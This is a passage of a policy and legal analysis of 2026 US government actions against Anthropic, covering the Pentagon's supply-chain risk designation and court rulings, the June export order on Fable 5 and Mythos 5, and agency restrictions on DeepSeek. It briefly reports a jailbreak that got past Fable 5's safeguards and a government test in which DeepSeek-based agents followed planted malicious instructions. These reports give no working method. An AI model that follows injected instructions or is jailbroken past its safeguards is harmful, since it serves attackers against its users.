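Lin's injunction of 26 March left the second designation in force, because only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under title 41, section 4713. Anthropic asked that court for an emergency suspension, which the court refused on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon therefore had a designation in force throughout, while the rest of the government had none.

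The two statutes define the risk differently. Lin read section 3252, which refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, as aimed at covert acts and hacks. In her view, a company that openly states its contract terms does not fit that description, and she saw no basis for inferring sabotage from stubbornness. Government lawyers had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Lin thought that if distrust were enough, the limits Congress had put on the Secretary would mean nothing.

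Section 4713 refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes his statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. On this view, a supplier that trains its own limits into a model manipulates it, even if it does so openly.

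Under that reasoning, nearly every supplier of AI would meet the definition, because every developer trains its models to refuse some things. Which of them were excluded would depend on the Secretary's judgment rather than the statute. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had stressed that the models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, that opacity cannot be the reason to single out one model if all such models are opaque.

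The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, gave a better answer to that objection at the same hearing. She argued that the issue of trust set Anthropic apart and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier that has refused two uses may refuse a third, which is a sensible reason for a customer to go elsewhere. It is less clear that this makes the supplier a security threat.

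Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She noted that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, a contractor that enforces its limits in an "honest and upfront" way falls outside the statute, even if the government dislikes those limits. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Clearinghouse's summary incorrectly says she argued that Anthropic met the definition.

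The courts also disagreed on matters that did not depend on the definition.

| Question | Lin, on section 3252 and the posts | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No. It made its position public and sabotaged nothing. | Yes. Motive is irrelevant. |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes. It wanted to make a public example of a critic. | No. It excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. |
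| Could it act before hearing Anthropic? | No. It showed no urgency. | Yes. It needed to move quickly, and any error over notice was harmless. |
| Did it need to weigh milder measures more fully? | Yes. Nothing in the record shows that it considered any. | No. Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every use. |

Katsas wrote that the panel had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two rulings are compatible on the first row. On the other three, the judges reached opposite answers about the same company and the same few weeks. This may be partly because Lin was also reviewing the two posts, whose language about arrogance and a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" was her best evidence of retaliation, while the panel reviewed a formal determination. A single statute would have removed the first disagreement, but removing the rest would have required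 a single court.

Section 4713 normally gives a supplier a warning and a chance to reply, but Hegseth claimed urgency and skipped both. Anthropic received the determination on 19 March, 16 days after he signed it, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026). It then objected, and Hegseth rejected the objection on 3 June. The majority reasoned that the earlier omission had done no harm, since Anthropic had now had its hearing and lost. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, in which the court refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

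Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with circuit precedent (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own words described other threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation stands. At both sides' request, the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been on hold while the D.C. Circuit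 case is pending.

### Who used Mythos, and under what rule

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, less than two weeks after the injunction. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. Press reports from about that time, which Anthropic filed as exhibits, said that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing procedures for agencies to use Mythos and that the NSA and NASA were already deploying it.

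No rule in force prohibited NASA's about-turn, although it looks like the clearest case of defiance because the agency had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's products in early March. NASA was a defendant, so from 26 March the injunction barred it from carrying out the President's order. The Pentagon's remaining designation did not cover it.

Much the same is true of other civilian users. Homeland Security was also a defendant, so reported use by its cyber agency, CISA, would have conflicted with the department's firewall order in early March but not with any ban after the injunction. The Federal Communications Commission, which made its purchases in May and July, is a slightly harder case because Anthropic had not sued it, so the injunction did not formally cover it. However, the only basis for objecting to those purchases was a presidential post that a federal judge had already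 stopped the defendant agencies from carrying out. The commission therefore broke no procurement ban and at most ignored an instruction of doubtful force.

A civilian agency could clearly have breached the President's order only during the 27 days between the post and the injunction. Even then, the post allowed six months for agencies "like the Department of War" that were already using Anthropic's products, and it did not specify which agencies qualified. Lin's order contains no example of a civilian agency that refused.

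The NSA's case is different because the agency belongs to the Pentagon and the section 4713 designation was in force when it reportedly began using Mythos. Its best defence is that the Pentagon was still phasing Claude out. The Pentagon's second removal memo, dated 2 April, gave its units until 29 September, so a unit that still had Claude on its systems in April had not missed the deadline. Government lawyers themselves told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

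Of all the uses reported, the NSA's use of Mythos comes closest to a breach. A phase-out lets people stop using something without disrupting their work, and adopting a model that was not yet public when the order came out does not serve that purpose. The NSA may have had an exemption. Anthropic also told the court that its effort to secure critical software was free for national security customers. If the NSA did not buy Mythos, a power over procurement might not have applied, but the instruction to clear Pentagon networks still would have.

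In June parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Two government acts that month might explain it. Early in June the Pentagon reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), but this changed nothing in practice, since the designation had been in force since March and the removal deadline was more than three months away. On 12 June Commerce imposed its export licence requirement on Anthropic's most capable models, which made Anthropic shut off access at once. The requirement was aimed at foreigners, but a supplier that cannot quickly tell its users apart by nationality has to cut off Americans as well.

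Judging only from the timing, the export order is the likelier cause of the NSA's loss of access. If the loss began before 12 June, or continued after the 18-day licence requirement ended, that would suggest the designation was the cause instead. If the export order was responsible, the Commerce Department briefly cut off the NSA's access, which the Pentagon's own ban had not done, and did so for an unrelated reason.

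The appeals court ruled four days before the 29 September deadline. The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but this gave Anthropic no relief because nobody had suspended the designation. Unless the Pentagon moved the date again, a unit that used Claude in October without a waiver was in breach. It is unclear whether earlier uses were also breaches.

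### An unlawful order checked, or a lawful one defeated

One reading of these events is that divided authority worked as intended. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had no statutory basis, and the President's order reached agencies with no part in national security. The Pentagon also abandoned its main technical claim. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in future updates, and by the summer government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

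Hegseth had also skipped checks meant to slow such a decision. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Congress requires the Secretary to explain to its committees which milder measures he considered, but the six identical letters sent to them contained no such explanation. These rules deliberately divide authority by requiring several offices to take part before a supplier is excluded, and the Secretary's office left the others out. Only a body outside the Pentagon noticed this and acted on it.

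The opposite reading is that a judge in California and some eager agencies undermined a legitimate decision about military risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit's ruling considerably strengthens this argument. If the majority is right, the Pentagon had identified a real risk under a valid law, and for six months other parts of the government strengthened the supplier's position by working with it.

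The division of authority, though, does not seem to have defeated much. The risk that the Pentagon described was a supplier withholding functions from soldiers, which is no reason to keep Claude out of NASA. The one designation that addressed the military risk never lapsed. The injunction may have delayed the Pentagon, since the second removal memo came a week after it, but that memo moved the deadline back by only 27 days. The government appealed against the injunction without asking for an emergency stay. When Lin refused a seven-day pause in August, she observed that officials had complied for more than five months without identifying any harm from doing so. They may have felt little need to identify any, because the other designation was still in force.

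The NSA's use of Mythos is the best evidence for the second reading, but no court or civilian agency caused it. The NSA is part of the department that had imposed the ban, and the White House, which had ordered the wider ban, was discussing cooperation with Anthropic at the time. Lin took this as a sign that officials never believed the threat was real. They could have replied that trusting a company to find flaws in software is different from trusting it in a weapon, but she noted that they offered no evidence to explain the contradiction. A simpler explanation is that senior officials changed their minds when a much more capable model appeared, which could also have happened under a single AI regulator.

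The ban on Claude is enough to disprove the claim that many separate agencies cannot carry out a ban quickly. It is also a documented example of courts narrowing a broad restriction to one that survived. It cannot be used to estimate how much prohibited use continues under a ban, because most of the use that looked like a violation was lawful once the injunction was in place, and the evidence for the one doubtful instance comes from press reports about a secretive agency.

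Anthropic is also an unusual target, because agencies liked its product and the company could afford to fight in two courts at once. Lin pointed out that the supply-chain law was written with foreign adversaries in mind, who usually lack due process rights or would be unlikely to use them. Judges would resist a ban on a foreign developer much less, and the officials who have to give up the model probably would too.

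## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

The ban on Claude depended on each agency removing it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two newer Claude models by writing to the company that ran them, and by the end of that evening no customer anywhere could use either one. Several bodies had a hand in the decision, so authority was less unified than the single department's signature suggests. The speed also depended a good deal on where the models ran.

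### From voluntary review to a compulsory licence

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. A May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before other partners got it, and some industry officials wanted a limit of 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order set the limit at 30 days. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies (Treasury, the NSA and CISA) had to consult. Commerce therefore had only an advisory role in the voluntary system, which did not yet exist when Anthropic launched its next models a week later.

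On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving organisations strong models for defensive security work. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 because it has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

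Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico a different account, saying that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

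On Friday 12 June senior officials pressed Dario Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He argued that the bypass was too narrow to pose the risk they feared. Commerce set a 90-minute deadline, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign person could use either model and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

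Two weeks of talks led Lutnick to ease the restrictions on 26 June. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the requirement on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

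In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with officials on release protocols for current and future models, as Baran reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep these commitments. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, but officials continued to influence access after it ended. On 2 July, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

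### Who wanted the order, and who tested the models

Lutnick alone signed the order, but the push for it came from other officials. According to Cai and Haslett, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met with other officials that Friday morning, before anyone had reached Amodei. Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, joined calls later that day.

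The NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out because it was concerned about Mythos, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Project Glasswing, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm without any such threat. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a person familiar with the matter said that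 suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak.

Neither motive fits the order well. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a rule about nationality does little to contain the jailbreak. Export law is meant for problems like suspected Chinese access, but one doubtful firm in one country does not justify a worldwide licence requirement. Officials probably used export law because it let them act the same day. The President's own order had ruled out using the review system as a mandatory licence, and a White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied".

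Officials in different agencies also seem to have judged the safeguards differently. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the White House had the NSA look at Amazon's findings, and that officials came away feeling they had "proof". But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it is unclear whether CAISI had formed that view by 12 June.

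Anthropic also told Axios that it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable 5. If so, one part of the government allowed the release and another stopped it three days later. In effect, Anthropic needed permission from every part of the government that could block the release, but it learned which parts those were only after the launch.

No named official has opposed the order. The closest thing to internal dissent is an administration official telling Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance and were now having second thoughts. Objections came mostly from outside the administration. More than 100 American and allied security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Six days into the order, in Rep. Liccardo's letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*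 (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick which parts of the executive branch had evaluated the models and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored", so it was unclear even to members of Congress who could end the order.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's export rules, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The same section sets out a process, involving other agencies and public notice, for identifying such technologies. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority he had to skip it.

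Lutnick based the is-informed letter on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows such letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing that risk. But Lutnick's licence requirement covered every foreign person in every country, which the firm called unprecedented.

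Both provisions concern exports, so Commerce also needed to show that someone abroad who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its outputs, or access to the running model.

Export rules apply most naturally to a model's weights, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, who may include some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

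Some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objected that Lutnick had required a licence for the two models but not for any of their outputs, and had not specified which controlled items the outputs would help to make.

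The access reading is closest to what Lutnick ordered, but BIS's past positions contradict it more clearly than any other reading. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June, and companies had widely relied on them. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought the law did not yet cover it.

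Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. With enough answers, a foreign laboratory can reproduce some of a model's ability without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responded with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a compiled program, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover source code but not compiled programs. This is a good argument about what the rules mean, but it is less convincing about the danger if laboratories really are distilling models systematically.

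Rozenshtein thought the order was at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. He wrote this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which showed that Lutnick had relied on a rule about military intelligence. Later that week, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to annul the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. It also argued that the models were informational materials,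 which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could therefore send another such letter without any ruling against it, and a company that received one could still cite the three advisory opinions.

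### What allied governments lost

By June, Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House. South Korean government agencies and companies had also recently joined, as Park reported in *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

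Lutnick made no exception for the UK, though its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before release and British security services had gained access to the earlier Mythos model through the institute. Chatham House listed non-US safety institutes among those the restriction shut out. Anthropic kept its other models available, so allied teams may have lost the June version of Mythos but kept access to the April one.

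In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argued that the order might have been misguided or disproportionate but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. American customers also lost the models in the first two weeks, which supports his view. The exemption of 26 June is harder to reconcile with it. According to Chatham House, every organisation on Lutnick's list was American, so US firms had Mythos 5 back while allied governments were still waiting.

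The German Marshall Fund found that allied governments' reactions were mixed. At the G7 summit in France, days after the shutdown, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the strongest models, and Amodei urged leaders not to "splinter" in their approach to AI regulation. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommended that the UK negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Under such a guarantee, Commerce officials would have to consider a promise to an ally before sending a letter, though they could still send it.

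The UK's position did not fully recover when the order ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, which had evaluated every previous Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American testers did get access. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US companies, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that season. Anthropic did not explain its decision, which may have been unrelated to the June order, though by then the company had promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models.

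### Why one letter was enough

| | Ban on Claude in government | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to carry it out | Each agency, and Pentagon contractors | Anthropic |
| Time allowed | Six months at the Pentagon | None |
| Time until use stopped | Days at some civilian agencies; unclear at the Pentagon | Under five hours |
| Permitted users affected | Firms that dropped Claude when no valid rule required it | Every American customer |
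| Court rulings | Two, with opposite results | None |

A developer that serves a model from computers it controls can cut off all its customers, so a regulator needs only that firm's cooperation. The earlier ban on Claude had required every agency to find and remove the model from its own systems, whereas the export order applied to Anthropic, which knew where its models were running and faced criminal penalties if it did not comply. The shutdown included the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which Anthropic also sells its models.

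Anthropic could cut off every user because it controlled the servers, but that control did not help it tell Americans from foreigners. If it had kept Americans connected, much of the checking would have passed to its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have had to block foreign employees from any internal tool or automated agent that sent requests to Fable 5. Thousands of firms would then have been enforcing the rule, and protection would have been only as strong as the least careful firm's checks. The total shutdown avoided this problem by also cutting off people whom the rule allowed to use the models.

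Those people bore most of the harm. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and American users went without it for 19 days. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. The NSA, which had pushed for the controls, lost Mythos 5. Defense One reported that two people familiar with the matter tied this loss to the export order, so the Pentagon's designation is an unlikely cause. A US official explained that the agency's red teams, which test its networks by attacking them, had been relying on Anthropic's Project Glasswing for their authority to use the model. Apparently nobody had arranged for a government user to keep its access when that programme stopped.

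The episode provides almost no evidence about leakage, because no foreigner could evade the licence requirement while the models were off for everybody. Access was selective only from 26 to 30 June, when vetted organisations could use one model. A licensing system that lasted a year would have given excluded users time to borrow American accounts, buy through resellers or train models on answers they had already collected. Foreign users could also switch to a rival, since Commerce had put no comparable model under licence, though OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request.

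Eighteen days is too short a time to tell whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic knew of no harm from a jailbreak of Fable 5 before the order, so there was no measured level of misuse for the order to reduce. Anthropic says the improved classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Officials might have gotten the same fix with a few more days of negotiation, although the threat of a shutdown may be why Anthropic built it so quickly.

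It is also hard to tell how much of the speed came from undivided authority, because the June order had both fewer officials who could block it and far fewer parties who had to carry it out than the ban on Claude did. The smaller number of parties probably mattered more. Most civilian agencies had obeyed the President's February post within days, and the slowest part of that ban was removing Claude from Pentagon systems. A letter to Anthropic would not have sped up that removal, because the company cannot shut down a model once it is on those systems. Having one signatory did save time before the June letter went out, since Lutnick needed no other agency's formal consent and no court had a chance to intervene.

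### The same order against an open-weight model

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June. Commerce could still have ordered Anthropic to take down the download page, but existing copies would have kept working, and Commerce would have had no list of users and no single company to write to. Its legal basis for an order would also have been weaker, because section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts software that is already widely disseminated.

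Anthropic's new classifier examines requests before they reach the model and sends blocked ones to an older, weaker Claude. This repair would also have failed on an open-weight model, because anyone running their own copy could leave the classifier out. To have much effect, an order would have to come before publication, so officials would need to test the model and decide while its developer still held the only copy. Under the June executive order, they could test it if the developer agreed, but they could not use the order to forbid the release.

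Open-weight models also limit what an order against a closed model can achieve. Anthropic repeated Amazon's test on other models and found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration of an attack. Moonshot releases its Kimi models for download, so if Anthropic's result is right, foreigners could use a downloaded model to do what the order was meant to stop them doing with Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the comparison covers one narrow technique, not everything Mythos 5 can do.

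The government can delay the spread of the stronger abilities for some time. In early June, Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind the leading systems in cyber capability (Figueiredo, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) concluded that American export controls cannot keep frontier AI from spreading, but Strait's estimate is compatible with the more modest aim of giving defenders a few months to repair their software first. The June order was badly designed for that aim because it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders for two weeks.

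## Comparing the rules on DeepSeek and other Chinese models across agencies, states and allies

Commerce could stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in an evening because Anthropic ran them. Governments outside China cannot do the same to DeepSeek's models or to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because both developers publish weights and anyone may already hold a copy. Governments have instead restricted their own staff, devices and contractors. Since January 2025, many bodies have separately restricted much the same products under different laws.

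### The app, the hosted service and the weights

People can use a DeepSeek model in three ways. They can use the company's app or website, which sends every prompt to DeepSeek's servers. They can buy access from a cloud firm elsewhere that hosts the published weights, in which case DeepSeek never receives the prompts. Or an organisation can download the weights, fine-tune them (train them further on its own data) and build the result into a product with a different name.

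Some reasons for a ban apply only to the app. Stephanie Foster, who heads Australia's Department of Home Affairs, justified the country's ban by citing DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that foreign officials could demand that data, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. That risk largely disappears when a model runs on a server in Canberra with no connection to China.

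Other reasons for restriction apply to the weights as well as the app. The House Select Committee on China alleged in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek that the app sent Americans' data to China and that the model covertly shaped its answers to match Communist Party propaganda. Any such bias stays in the model when someone else hosts it, unless further training removes it.

For an evaluation published on 30 September 2025, CAISI downloaded the weights of three DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so the results did not depend on DeepSeek's service. It built agents on the models and planted malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading US models. This is a good reason to keep such a model away from email and passwords, but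 it matters much less for a model that only summarises documents and has no tools. The tested models are more than a year old, and newer Chinese models may do better or worse.

### Restrictions since January 2025

Few drafters mentioned weights, so the last column of the table often rests on interpretation.

| Date | Body and legal basis | Whom it binds | What it covers | Does it reach the weights? |
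|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | US Navy, staff email | Navy personnel | Any use of DeepSeek | Yes, on its wording |
| 30 January 2025 | US House of Representatives, administrative notice | House staff | DeepSeek for official work | Unclear |
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority, EU privacy law | DeepSeek | Processing Italian users' data | No |
| 31 January 2025 | NASA, internal memo | NASA staff | DeepSeek products with NASA data or on NASA devices and networks | Probably |
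| 31 January 2025 | Texas, governor's order | Users of state devices | DeepSeek's app and several other Chinese apps | No |
| 3 February 2025 | Taiwan, cabinet decision | Government agencies | DeepSeek's AI service | Unclear |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia, protective security direction | Federal departments, politicians and their staff | DeepSeek products, applications and web services | Arguably |
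| 10 February 2025 | New York, governor's order | Users of state devices and networks | DeepSeek's app | No |
| 11 February 2025 | Virginia, Executive Order 46 | State employees | DeepSeek's app on state devices and networks | No |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator, privacy law | DeepSeek | New downloads of the app, until 28 April | No |
| By mid-March 2025 | US Commerce Department, staff emails | Staff of several bureaus | DeepSeek's apps and websites on official devices | No |
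| December 2025 | US Congress, section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Any AI that DeepSeek or High Flyer developed | Yes |
| December 2025 | US Congress, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek and its successors on their systems | Yes, on those systems |

Ten of these bodies acted within about three weeks, without orders from a common superior. They were reacting to the same news, and most restricted the app on official devices. Linked decisions like these make it harder to seek out a lenient authority, but they also spread mistakes. In this case, the rules left the same gap by not covering the model's weights. Virginia's order, for example, kept state employees from opening DeepSeek's app at work but did not address a supplier's chatbot that ran the same model on an American cloud.

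The legal basis for each rule explains some of the gap. Italian and Korean regulators used privacy law, which let them protect all residents, not only officials, but gave them no power over copies of the model that send no data to DeepSeek. The Korean suspension did not remove the app from phones that already had it. Governors used their control over state equipment, so they could restrict state devices and networks but not the private firms that build on the weights.

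Congress went furthest. Section 1532, as reproduced in AGORA, also covers "successor" AI from DeepSeek and binds contractors on Pentagon work wherever the model runs. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the wider ban that Congress asked the Secretary to consider. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), much like Legis1, describes section 1532 as a general prohibition on AI from China and three other countries. A contractor who relied on that summary would stop using Qwen when the law did not require it, much as some firms did with Claude.

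### Australia's copies of one direction

Australian governments have followed one another's restrictions on DeepSeek without being required to. According to the Department of Home Affairs, its secretary can issue a direction about a security risk after taking advice from technical agencies, and the head of each federal body must follow it. Secretary Foster's direction on DeepSeek of 4 February 2025 bound departments, politicians and their staff, according to Startup Daily's *Chinese gen AI app DeepSeek has been banned from Australian government devices* (2025). It did not bind the states, which have their own public services.

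At least five states then adopted their own rules. Tasmania's premier issued a direction under the state's version of the federal framework, according to the Tasmanian Government. Western Australia told its agencies to remove DeepSeek and report their compliance by 19 February, 15 days after the federal order (WA Government, 2025). The South Australian Government's ruling does not cover personal devices. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* is worded more broadly and covers anything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which could include weights that reach an agency through a cloud host.

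This took little coordination because the states accepted the federal assessment instead of making their own. Their rules differ mostly in scope. Western Australia stated that its order did not extend to other AI products, so an official could have tried Qwen, another Chinese model, under the state's general AI policy.

Rules that name one company also go out of date quickly. Queensland repealed its *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025) in the month it took effect and replaced it with a policy on restricted products in general, according to the state government's record of the policy. In October 2025 Foster made a similar change for federal bodies by introducing a "Deny List" of products, according to Cyber Daily. She also required them to adopt policies on sharing risk assessments through a central service, although they need only "consider" sharing each one. With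 a list, one office can add a model without a new order, and every body on the system then gets the same answer about whether that model is allowed.

### Chinese developers other than DeepSeek

In the United States, different lists cover different companies for different purposes. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in 2026. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), a July memo from the Pentagon's procurement office, bars contracting officers from awarding new contracts to listed companies that operate in the United States, or to firms they control. For this rule, the Pentagon also treats Chinese entities on Commerce's Entity List, a list of foreign parties that face special export restrictions, as Chinese military companies. The Entity List includes Zhipu, another Chinese developer of open-weight models.

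Alibaba sued, and on 5 July a federal court in California ordered the Pentagon to suspend one consequence of the listing. Firms whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba can keep winning Pentagon contracts until the judge rules on Alibaba's request for a longer suspension, or until 60 days after the hearing. A court has again divided a restriction, but this time only a minor part is suspended, and contracting officers must still treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose.

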